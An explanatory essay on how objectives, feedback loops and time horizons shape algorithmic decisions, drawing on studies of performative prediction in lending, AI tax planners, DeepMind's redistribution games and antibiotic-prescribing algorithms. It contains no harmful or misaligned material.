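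The method had a much smaller downside when Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on text completion. They trained simple models to suggest the next word, using 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. They varied the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%, and for each mixture they trained one model to minimize average error and another to minimize worst-case error. Paid participants then retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one of the models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system.

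The researchers used the answers from 1,000 participants to simulate how the user population would change. For the minority dialect, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who stayed from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for the majority dialect fell only slightly. If the retention rates held for five rounds and no new users came, 44% of the minority-dialect users would remain instead of 17%.

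The test gives good evidence that the training method changes how people rate the suggestions, but weaker evidence about who would leave. Participants typed tweets the researchers had assigned, and nobody had to decide whether to give up a service they relied on.

The method also has trouble distinguishing a badly served minority from bad data, because both produce large errors. Someone who deliberately fed the system nonsense could make it prioritize that data over real users. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans or admissions, where the people it protects might not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

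### Predictions that change what they predict

In both lending and retention, a model changes the data it is later applied to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome.

With $D(\theta)$ again standing for the data that result from using model $\theta$, there are two ways to define a good model. A stable model has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself:

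$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Retraining a stable model on its own data would give the same model again. An optimal model has the lowest error when every candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are safer and half are riskier. If the bank treated everyone alike, 70% of the safer borrowers and 30% of the riskier ones would repay. The bank's model predicts repayment rates of $0.5+\theta$ for the safer borrowers and $0.5-\theta$ for the riskier ones, and the bank uses these predictions to set interest rates. Those interest rates move the actual repayment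 rates to $0.5 \pm (0.2 + 0.2\theta)$.

The first model uses data from before the bank varied its interest rates, so $\theta = 0.2$ and it predicts that 30% of the riskier borrowers will repay. Higher interest then reduces their repayment rate to 26%. The bank retrains the model to predict 26%, the repayment rate falls to 25.2%, and after a few more rounds the prediction and the repayment rate both settle at 25%.

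| Model | Predicted repayment, riskier borrowers | Actual repayment, riskier borrowers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk. Its predictions are wrong on average for both kinds of borrower, but they push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes prediction error, and riskier borrowers default most often under it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the related point that accurate predictions are possible even when they influence outcomes, but are often undesirable.

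### Why retraining may reach only a stable model

Each time the bank retrains, it picks the model that best fits the latest data, without considering how a different model would change those data. Once the predictions match the data, retraining no longer changes the model, so the bank never discovers that predicting 16.7% would lower its error. To find that out, it would have to experiment with different models or know how borrowers respond.

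Retraining is certain to reach a stable model only under certain conditions. The later overview *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the main one as

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how quickly its slope can change. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that under similar conditions the stable and optimal models are close together. "Close" depends on the strength of the response, though. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all the models available.

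Some systems have no stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that becomes congested because so many drivers follow a prediction that it will be the fastest. An app that sends everyone down whichever of two roads was faster the day before will keep switching between them. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that there may also be no stable model when decisions depend on a cut-off, as lending decisions usually do.

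### Evidence from real platforms

Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service in Japan, recently tested whether giving badly served users more attention would keep them from leaving. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports that users with few recent employer matches were much more likely to stop using the service. The service had been ranking candidates by their chance of a match, which gave the most exposure to people who already had plenty.

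From 10 November to 8 December 2025, the service changed how it ranked candidates for about 3,000 recruiters and kept the old ranking for about 3,000 others. The new ranking moved candidates up if they had received fewer than three recent messages from recruiters and had a reasonable chance of a match. The odds that a user would leave were 4.3% lower with the new ranking, but this could easily have been chance ($p = 0.128$). The result is consistent with anything from a reduction of about 10% to an increase of about 1%.

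The experiment probably understated any real effect, because about two thirds of the users in each group had also appeared in the other group's rankings. Four weeks is also a short time to measure whether people leave. The service found no sign that companies were more likely to leave, so the change may be worth a longer trial.

People who get worse treatment don't always leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) followed drivers on an online platform and counted those who received no new reviews by December 2018 as having left. The odds of leaving were about 12% lower for minority drivers than for others. New drivers were much more likely to leave than established ones, but the study found no evidence that this difference was larger for minorities. Drivers may stay because they need the income or have few alternatives, so a platform that tracks only departures could miss discrimination.

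Some organisations don't collect the data they need to measure their own influence. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department predicted which pupils were at risk of dropping out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the predictions and did not systematically record how schools responded. If a pupil marked as high risk graduated, the department could not easily tell whether the school had helped or the prediction had been wrong.

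### Objections to the simple models of behaviour

Credit-score data have a similar gap because they show who repaid but not how the loan or refusal affected people afterwards, so researchers have to assume those effects. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) divides scores into ten levels and assumes that borrowers move up one level if they repay and down one if they default. In Liu's model, a default lowers a score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. If a default instead lowered a score by 75 points in the worked example, approving 80% of the disadvantaged group would raise its average score by 12 points instead of lowering it by 12.

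Another weakness is that Liu and colleagues assume a refusal has no average effect on a person's score, although they note that researchers could easily add one. Someone who can't get a loan may miss a chance to train for a better job, or may work harder to qualify next time. *Equal Improvability* (2022) describes a simulation in which rejected people improved less than the researchers had first assumed. In that simulation, several standard fairness rules increased long-term inequality.

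Approval can also raise or lower people's effort. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 study that contrasts a "leg-up" effect, in which approval helps people become better qualified, with a "lack of motivation" effect, in which easy approval gives them less reason to try. The same fairness rule reduced inequality when the leg-up effect was stronger, but could increase it when the lack of motivation effect was stronger. A bank can't tell which effect is stronger from data on its customers at a single point in time.

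The theory of performative prediction makes the stronger assumption that the same model always leads to the same data. This may not hold for the voice assistant. If the company restored the first version, the minority users who left might not return, because they may never hear about the change or may have got used to a competitor.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) includes some of this history in a lending simulator, where groups that the bank keeps refusing gradually stop applying. When the bank followed equal opportunity, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed for equal wealth, nearly everyone received a loan and the wealth gap closed, while the bank kept about two thirds of its maximum profit.

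The simulator makes lending look safer for borrowers than Liu's model does. In the simulator, borrowers who repay become wealthier, but those who default become no poorer, so approving too many people can hurt only the bank. Palit and colleagues defend simulation by arguing that testing on real borrowers would require the lender to use some rules it expects to harm them. That is a good reason to start with a simulation, but a lender would still need to find out how default affects its own customers before relying on the result.

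## Taxes and shared resources designed by AI: effects on growth

Palit and colleagues used their simulator to compare lending rules that people had written. Other researchers have trained AI planners to write their own rules for setting taxes or sharing out money in a simulated economy or a game. The participants respond to the rules, and the planner adjusts them to raise a score, such as total income or the number of votes it wins.

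An AI planner that chooses taxes using a simulation can miss a long-run effect if the simulation leaves it out, even if the planner's objective measures welfare perfectly and has no time limit. In a real country, for example, a tax that discourages people from learning a trade lowers their incomes for years. If nobody in the simulation can learn a trade, the planner's choices won't account for that loss.

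### How the AI Economist works

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that learned to set income taxes. In the main simulation, four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. Building a house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. The simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and shares it equally among the agents.

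Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with its coins and falls with the work it has done. The planner learns to maximise social welfare, given how the agents behave. This two-level learning is unstable because every tax change alters what the agents should do, and agents that have not yet adapted give the planner misleading results. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then gradually introduced random ones. By the time the planner began to optimise, the agents had learned to respond to a wide range of tax rates.

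One of the planner's two objectives was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the agents have. For $N$ agents, equality is

$$1 - \frac{N}{N-1} \times \text{Gini}$$

where the Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything.

Suppose four agents have 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. The total is 200, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 and equality is 0.33, so the total multiplied by equality is about 67. If higher taxes lead to holdings of 25, 30, 35 and 80, the total falls to 170 but equality rises to 0.67, and the product rises to about 113. The planner would accept this 15% loss of output. The planner's other objective was a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on poorer agents.

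The planner's reward at each step is the change in social welfare since the previous step, so without discounting, its rewards would add up to the level of welfare at the end of the tenth year. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), gives a discount factor of 0.998 per step, or an effective horizon of five tax years.

### Results against standard tax formulas

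Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula sets the tax rate on an extra unit of income at

$$\tau = \frac{1-G}{1-G+a\,e}$$

where $G$ is how much weight society gives to people above that income, $a$ describes how incomes are distributed there, and $e$ is the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to taxes.

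Saez derived the formula for an economy in which each person decides only how much to work. In a simulation of that kind with 100 agents, the AI planner set nearly the same tax rates as the formula. In the main simulation with four agents, it beat the Saez formula by more than 8% on weighted utility and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

With four agents, the planner set the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and lower rates on the brackets just below and above. The economy without taxes produced the most and was the least equal.

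The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to taxes doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the gatherers' incomes, although the tax didn't apply to them. Estimating the elasticity from the simulated tax records gives about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare with an elasticity of about 3. If $1-G$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 1.5, for example, the formula gives a tax rate of 31% with the first elasticity and 12% with the second. Zheng and colleagues used the elasticity that worked best, so the comparison was fair to the formula.

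### Responses the simulation left out

| Response to a tax | Possible in the simulation? |
|---|---|
| Working less | Yes |
| Switching between gathering and building | Yes |
| Trading less, which changes prices | Yes |
| Shifting income from one tax year to another | Yes |
| Hiding income | No, the planner sees all income |
| Saving and investing | No, coins earn no return and a house pays only once |
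| Learning new skills or inventing better methods | No, agents keep the same skills throughout |
| Moving abroad | No, the same agents stay to the end |

Agents with high incomes learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. The planner still raised welfare. Economists would have found it very hard to derive this behaviour by hand, which is one of the better arguments for simulations with learning agents.

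Most of the missing responses affect growth. Suppose a new tax schedule immediately raises the score, equality times productivity, by 12% but slows growth from 3% to 2% a year. If equality stays at its new level, the score is still almost 2% higher than under the old taxes after ten years. It falls behind in the twelfth year and is 31% lower after 50 years. These growth rates are invented, and the AI planner's taxes might not slow growth at all. But the simulation could not have shown such a loss, because nothing in it links taxes to growth and it stops after ten years.

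Natural resources can't run out either. When agents empty a cell of wood or stone, it has a 1% chance of refilling at each step, however much they have gathered elsewhere.

The omissions don't all favour high taxes. The simulated government returns all its revenue to the agents, so it can't build schools or roads that would raise later incomes. Redistribution itself could also increase growth by reducing risk, as in the theoretical model in *Redistribution spurs growth by using a portfolio effect on human capital* (2012). Suppose each person's income is equally likely to double or to fall by 60% each year. Someone whose income doubles one year and falls by 60% the next ends up with 20% less than they started with. If a large group pools its income and shares it equally every year, the group's income grows by about 20% a year.

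Zheng and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the "Lucas critique", the objection that past data don't show how people will respond to a new policy. Their agents adapt to each new tax, but only in ways the simulation allows.

### Simulators with savings and capital

Later simulators fill in some of the gaps. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, let up to 10,000 households choose how much to save as well as how much to work. A bank turns their savings into capital for firms, and output is

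$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. If $\alpha$ is one third, a tax that reduces capital by 10% lowers both output and wages by about 3.5%. The planner can therefore see some of the damage that a tax does to investment. It still can't see effects on innovation, because output depends only on capital and labour, and households' productivity changes at random instead of through training.

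Mi and colleagues also tried making economic growth the planner's objective. With one learning algorithm, the government raised taxes on income and wealth early in training, and households responded by working more and consuming less. Their extra savings gave firms more capital, so output rose. But the objective did not account for the leisure and consumption that households gave up, and their utility fell. At the end, annual utility averaged 8.7 for the richest tenth and −25.6 for the poorest half.

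When the objective was welfare, the algorithm with the highest welfare had only about a sixth of the output per person of the algorithm with the highest output. So adding capital to a simulation lets a planner take growth into account, but someone still has to decide how much to value growth.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) extends TaxAI with a basic income that the government learns to set along with its taxes. Other recent planners use language models. The one in *LLM Economist* (2025) reached about the same welfare as the Saez formula, while the one in *TaxAgent* (2025) did better than the formula by increasing equality with little loss of productivity. But beating the Saez formula is weak evidence about growth, because the formula was not designed for an economy that changes over time.

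### A redistribution rule that players voted for

An AI planner can also learn from real people. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to design a rule that players would vote for. In all, 4,776 people took part in the three main experiments.

Players were in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of 10 coins or fewer. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and the planner divided the fund among them. After ten rounds under each of two rules, they voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. Training the planner on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how real players contributed and voted, then trained the planner to win the networks' votes.

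| Rival rule | Share who preferred the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
| Players get back their own contribution plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule that an AI designed for perfectly rational players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule also rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half, which discouraged players from living off others' contributions. When the richest player had five times as many coins as the others, the AI's rule was no more popular than the third rule in the table.

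The game does let players change how much they contribute in response to the payout rule. The rule designed for rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, which should have won it a majority of the votes. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less.

However, no rule could affect how many coins players received in the next round. A group with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 gets 22 coins every round, even if nobody has contributed anything. Over ten rounds, such a group can earn between 220 and 352 coins in total. The planner also had no memory, so its decisions depended only on the current round.

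### A renewable stock

Fish and forests don't come back in full each round whatever people do. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish and is full at the start. If people leave $S$ tonnes after a harvest, the stock grows before the next one by

$$0.5 \times S \times \left(1 - \frac{S}{100}\right)$$

An objective that counts only one round scores highest when people take all 100 tonnes of fish in the lake. If they take 50 tonnes in the first round, the remaining 50 grow by 12.5, and they can take 12.5 in every later round without reducing the stock. Over 20 rounds, this yields 287.5 tonnes, and the lake still has fish.

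| Stock left after each harvest | First harvest | Each later harvest | Total after 1 round | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 75 | 9.4 | 75 | 112.5 | 253.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 100 | 287.5 |
| 75 | 25 | 9.4 | 25 | 62.5 | 203.1 |

The best plan in the table changes with the horizon. Someone who counted only five rounds would leave 25 tonnes, which keeps the fish stock alive but reduces the catch over 20 rounds by 34 tonnes. An objective that covers exactly 20 rounds gives no value to fish left at the end, so the optimiser would take all 62.5 tonnes in the last round. This raises the total catch to 337.5 tonnes and empties the lake. Heavy discounting can also empty the lake. With a discount factor of two thirds or less, the best plan is to take all the fish immediately, since the stock never grows by more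 than 50% a round.

Economists usually explain overfishing as a "tragedy of the commons", in which many users each take too much because most of the loss falls on the others. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studies this conflict using agents that learn by trial and error. The lake in the example has only one decision-maker, so the short horizon empties it without any such conflict.

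### A shared pool that can run out

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game built around a stock of this kind. Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, the planner offers part of the pool to each player, who keeps some and returns the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40% and goes back into the pool. The pool can't exceed 200 units, and if it runs out, the game ends.

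If the planner offers the whole pool every round, players can keep at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.4} \approx 29\%$$

without shrinking it. At that rate they keep about 57 units a round between them, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they keep half instead, they get 100 units in the first round, but the pool shrinks by 30% each time and they can never collect more than 333 in total.

The planner learned to maximise the total that players kept over 40 rounds. Unlike the 2022 planner, it had a memory of earlier rounds, and its inputs included the size of the pool. The first experiment compared it with three simpler rules, using 640 people in 160 groups.

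| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Games in which all four players were still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offers | 5% | 5% |
| Offers in proportion to what players last returned | 60% | 0% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| AI planner | 65% | About 36% |

Players kept about two and a half times as much under the AI planner as under proportional offers, the best of the simpler rules. They also shared it more equally, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

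Equal offers failed because players who returned nothing still got a full share. Under proportional offers, a player who returned nothing once received nothing from then on, which often left one player to maintain the pool alone. The AI planner usually cut off such players for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to encourage them to contribute again. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was large.

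The 2022 game could not have shown the value of adjusting to the size of the pool, because the number of coins each player received did not change between rounds. Contributions under equal sharing declined in that game too, but players lost only the gains they could have made from the fund. In the 2025 game, the same behaviour used up what everyone would have received later. The 2025 game also showed that a harsh rule can preserve a resource while driving out most of the people who depend on it, and someone who monitored only the pool would not notice that they had left.

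The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copies the planner's main pattern. If the pool contains $R$ units, the rule divides a share $(R/200)^{22}$ equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The share divided equally is 100% for a full pool of 200 units, 32% for a pool of 190 and 10% for a pool of 180. In a test with new players, this rule did about as well as the AI planner and led to more equal results.

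Players later earned more under a retrained planner than under the simple rule, but with less equality, which the planner's objective didn't include. They preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. Some of that preference may come from the instructions, which described how the simple rule worked but gave only the goal of the AI planner.

In the last experiment, groups played three games in a row. Those under proportional offers read that the pool would last if everyone kept 29%, but knowing this was not enough. The amount they kept still fell from the first game to the third, while it rose under the AI planner.

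Even this game leaves out growth beyond the starting point. Players can restore the pool but never raise its limit of 200 units, so no rule could make everyone richer later by encouraging investment today. Players also gain nothing from whatever is left in the pool at the end.

### Do the results apply to real economies?

Experiments with four players sharing imaginary flowers, or ten simulated house builders, may provide very little evidence about a national economy. The researchers largely agree. Zheng and colleagues write that their results are not ready for real-world policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), is presented as a proof of concept. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) adds that results from simulated data are only as good as the model and its fit to real data.

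Results from the simulators are another reason for caution. In one of TaxAI's tests, the economy without taxes lasted only one year, while the best algorithms kept theirs going for 300. In *EconGym* (2025), a newer simulator, Saez taxes led to about 5% more output than taxes based on real data. When the simulation included a central bank that also followed real data, Saez taxes led to 21% less output. A government could have reached opposite conclusions about which taxes were better for the economy, depending on which version it relied on.

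The evidence from Koster's pool game is stronger because the researchers tested their predictions on new people. They used simulated players to predict, correctly, that the simple rule would do about as well as the AI planner, even though the simulated players had not been trained on that rule. This shows that a model of behaviour can carry over to new rules within the same game, but not that it would carry over to people deciding whether to start a business. The participants also all came from the UK and the US.

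Mi and colleagues set the starting conditions in TaxAI using a 2022 survey of American household finances. This helps, but a survey of what people own doesn't show how they would respond to a new tax. A more convincing test would be to give a simulator only data from before a past tax reform and check whether it predicts what people then did, including how much they invested and how many moved away. Researchers could also check whether a policy still performs best when they change doubtful parts of the model. In EconGym, the Saez taxes did not.

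The next step could be a small trial where mistakes are easy to reverse. Koster and colleagues suggest queues in amusement parks and incentives in online communities. Such trials would have to run long enough for people to settle into new habits. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) found that a default setting that encouraged restraint led people to take less from a shared resource at first, but the effect soon faded.

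Effects on growth would be harder to test, because training and innovation can take decades to change incomes. Researchers would need surrogates such as investment, course enrolment and emigration, and these would have to keep predicting growth after a planner began to optimise them.

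## Antibiotic choice and the counting of future people

An antibiotic's effectiveness is a shared resource that people can deplete, like the fish in the lake. Each course of treatment kills susceptible bacteria and spares resistant ones, so the more doctors prescribe a drug, the less often it cures later patients. An algorithm that picks the drug most likely to cure each patient leaves out this effect on later patients.

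Urinary tract infections show the conflict. Patients usually need a prescription at once, but laboratory tests take days to show which drugs will work. American guidelines recommend two "first-line" drugs, nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The "second-line" drugs, ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin, work against more kinds of bacteria, but they can have serious side effects, and heavy use adds to resistance.

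*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) studied samples from women treated at two Boston hospitals. In 2014–16, the bacteria resisted ciprofloxacin in 6.4% of cases, nitrofurantoin in 11.0% and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in 19.6%. One method tested in the paper considered only which drug had the lowest predicted chance of resistance, and it almost always recommended second-line drugs.

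### An algorithm that holds back second-line drugs

The same research group built a system that recommends second-line drugs only when necessary. In *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship*, Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues (2020) trained models on the records of 10,053 women treated between 2007 and 2013. The models use information such as the patient's earlier infections and prescriptions to estimate the chance that an infection will resist each of the four drugs.

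The system then applies a threshold to each estimate and recommends the narrowest drug that passes. MIT News' *Algorithm reduces use of riskier antibiotics for UTIs* explains that a doctor might accept a 10% risk of failure for a urinary infection but only 1% for some bloodstream infections. If a patient's risk is 8% with nitrofurantoin and 3% with ciprofloxacin, the system recommends nitrofurantoin at a 10% threshold and ciprofloxacin at a 5% threshold.

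The researchers tested the system on 3,629 women treated from 2014 to 2016. The laboratory had tested each sample against all four drugs, so the researchers could check every recommendation, even for drugs the patient never took. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment*, the system recommended second-line drugs in 11% of cases, 67% less often than the doctors. It chose a drug the bacteria resisted in 9.8% of cases, 18% less often than the doctors. Following the guidelines perfectly would have led to a similar rate, 10.7%.

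In 1,157 cases, the doctor chose a second-line drug and the system chose a first-line one. Kanjilal and colleagues report that the first-line drug would have worked against the bacteria in 1,066 of these cases, or 92%. In the other 91, the patient would have received a drug that the bacteria resisted.

These are strong results for a comparison with past decisions, but no patient took a drug because the system recommended it. The researchers say that only a randomised trial could prove its value. They also did not measure whether resistance would fall. Instead, they used the number of second-line prescriptions as a proxy for future resistance. This treats all second-line prescriptions as equally harmful and all first-line prescriptions as harmless, although first-line drugs also promote resistance.

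### How the weight on second-line use changes the best policy

Boominathan and colleagues made the trade-off explicit by giving each prescription the reward

$$\omega Y + (1-\omega)(1-C)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the drug works against the bacteria and 0 if it doesn't, and $C$ is 1 for a second-line drug and 0 for a first-line one. The number $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a cure matters compared with avoiding second-line drugs. Under this reward, one second-line prescription is as bad as $(1-\omega)/\omega$ failed treatments. At $\omega = 0.88$, one of the settings the researchers examined, that is about 0.14, so the system would accept one more failed treatment to avoid about seven second-line prescriptions.

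The next table applies different weights to results from the 2014–16 samples. It counts a treatment as failed if the bacteria resisted the drug, and the best policy is the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{failed treatments} + \text{weight} \times \text{second-line prescriptions}$$

| Policy | Failed treatments per 1,000 | Second-line prescriptions per 1,000 | Weights at which it is the best of the five |
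|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin for everyone | 64 | 1,000 | Below 0.036 |
| Learned policy with moderate second-line use | 90 | 282 | 0.036 to 0.066 |
| Learned policy with very little second-line use | 108 | 10 | 0.066 to 0.2 |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 110 | 0 | Above 0.2 |
| The doctors' actual choices | 119 | 336 | None |

The doctors' choices are not the best at any weight, because both learned policies have fewer failures and fewer second-line prescriptions. But so does giving everyone nitrofurantoin, which needs no machine learning. The more cautious learned policy prevents only two more failures per 1,000 than that simple rule. The algorithm's advantage is larger at lower weights, where it has to work out which patients need a second-line drug. (Nitrofurantoin for everyone would not be safe in practice, since it is unsuitable for infections that may have reached the kidneys.)

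The right weight depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose 1,000 second-line prescriptions cause 10 extra failed treatments in every later year. A planner who counts five years of failures gets 50, or a weight of 0.05 per prescription, and should choose the policy with moderate second-line use. Over ten years the weight is 0.10, and the planner should choose almost no second-line use. Over thirty years it is 0.30, and everyone should get nitrofurantoin. The choice of horizon can decide who gets which treatment, as with the five-year cap on the benefit of a liver.

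### Putting resistance itself into the objective

Some newer models include resistance directly instead of counting prescriptions. Lee and Blumberg (2026), in *abx_amr_simulator*, present a simulator for training prescribing agents by reinforcement learning. It treats resistance to each drug like air in a leaky balloon. Prescriptions add pressure, some of the pressure leaks away over time, and the remaining pressure determines how likely a new infection is to resist the drug. At each step, the agent's reward is

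$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{benefit to current patients} + \lambda \times \text{community reward}$$

where the community reward is higher when resistance is lower. The user chooses $\lambda$. Lee and Blumberg describe the tool but do not report which policies do best in it.

Even with $\lambda = 0$, an agent with a long enough horizon would have a reason to limit antibiotic use, because resistance reduces the benefit to patients it treats later. A positive $\lambda$ can therefore count some of that harm twice. A positive $\lambda$ makes more sense if it represents harm the simulator leaves out, such as resistant infections in people the agent never treats.

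*Optimal One Health control of antimicrobial resistance* (2026) uses data from Burkina Faso to plan measures against resistant bacteria. The plan minimises

$$\int_0^T \Big[\, w \cdot m(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k B_k u_k(t)^2 \Big]\,dt$$

where $m(t)$ is how common resistant bacteria are in each part of the model, $w$ contains the weights on those parts, $u_k$ is the effort put into measure $k$, and $B_k$ sets its cost. This objective counts resistance itself, but only until time $T$. It gives no value to low resistance at the end, so it has the same flaw as the 20-round fishing plan that emptied the lake in the last round.

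Hospital trials still measure antibiotic use. The INSPIRE trials in the United States tested prompts that appear when a doctor orders a broad antibiotic for a patient with less than a 10% risk of a multidrug-resistant infection. Healio's *Algorithm-driven alerts help identify best antibiotic for patients with pneumonia, UTI* (2024) reports that the prompts cut days on the broadest initial treatments by 28% for pneumonia and 17% for urinary infections. ContagionLive (2025) notes that days of such treatment were the trials' primary measure. The results are good evidence that an algorithm can change what doctors prescribe, but they don't show how much resistance the change prevents.

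In *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies of AI systems for hospital patients. Doctors had used only three of the systems to treat people. The review's outcomes included deaths, length of stay and choice of drug, but not resistance in later patients.

One of the ten studies was a later test by Kanjilal's group on 29,508 past cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model reduced treatment that was too narrow from 9.4% to 7.3% of cases, but raised the use of broad antibiotics from 89.3% to 92.4%. It does better than the doctors only if one broad prescription is considered less than about two thirds as bad as one treatment that is too narrow. Most people would probably accept that weighting for sepsis, but it is still a judgement.

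### Who should set the weight

Kanjilal told MIT News that the system makes it possible to ask doctors what risk of treatment failure they would accept in return for using fewer second-line drugs. Boominathan and colleagues likewise offer a set of policies, each best for a different weighting of treatment failure against second-line drug use, and leave the choice to the user.

Doctors already disagree about this trade-off. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, estimated the weights implied by Danish doctors' decisions about whether to prescribe an antibiotic before test results arrived. On average, doctors treated the social cost of one prescription as 0.56 of the health benefit of curing one patient, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one doctor in six is below 0.43 and one in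 six is above 0.69. (These weights apply to any antibiotic, so they are not comparable with those in the table.)

Better predictions let doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics with a smaller drop in the number of infections treated. In Ribers and Ullrich's simulations, giving doctors a prediction for each patient cut prescribing by 25.4%, and doctors treated 13.2% fewer bacterial infections at the first visit. When doctors instead gave more weight to resistance, without better information, prescribing fell by the same amount but they treated 20.0% fewer infections. A third policy, which moved prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients, cut prescribing by 10.0% while treating just as many infections. That is an improvement however much weight resistance is given. For larger cuts, the best policy depends on that weight, and *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019) acknowledges that researchers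 do not know which trade-off a policy maker would prefer.

Another approach takes the weights from clinicians. Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, asked 49 UK clinicians to rank imaginary antibiotics by features such as toxicity and World Health Organization category. The organisation's "Access" category contains narrower drugs that are less likely to cause resistance. In a simulation with 336 emergency patients, the resulting algorithm chose an Access drug that worked against the bacteria in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the doctors. Across all categories, the algorithm chose a drug that worked about as often as the doctors did.

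The choice of clinicians affected the result, though. Nitrofurantoin scored highest using the weights from most specialties, but gentamicin scored highest using those from surgeons and intensive care specialists. Only five general practitioners took part, although most antibiotic prescriptions come from primary care.

Whether members of the public put the individual patient or society first depends on what they know and whose treatment is at stake. Dao, Douglas and colleagues (2019), in *Impartiality and infectious disease*, surveyed 158 Americans. Asked about medical decisions in general, 50.3% put the patient first and 32.0% put society first. When the question concerned antibiotics and explained resistance, 39.2% put the patient first and 45.5% put society first. People were less willing to put society first when they imagined being the patient. The sample was small and the scenarios involved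 only mild infections.

A public health body seems better placed to set the weight than a doctor treating one patient, because it is also responsible for later patients. It could publish the weight and revise it as scientists learn how much resistance each prescription causes. But the patients of twenty years from now, who have the most at stake, can't take part in a survey.

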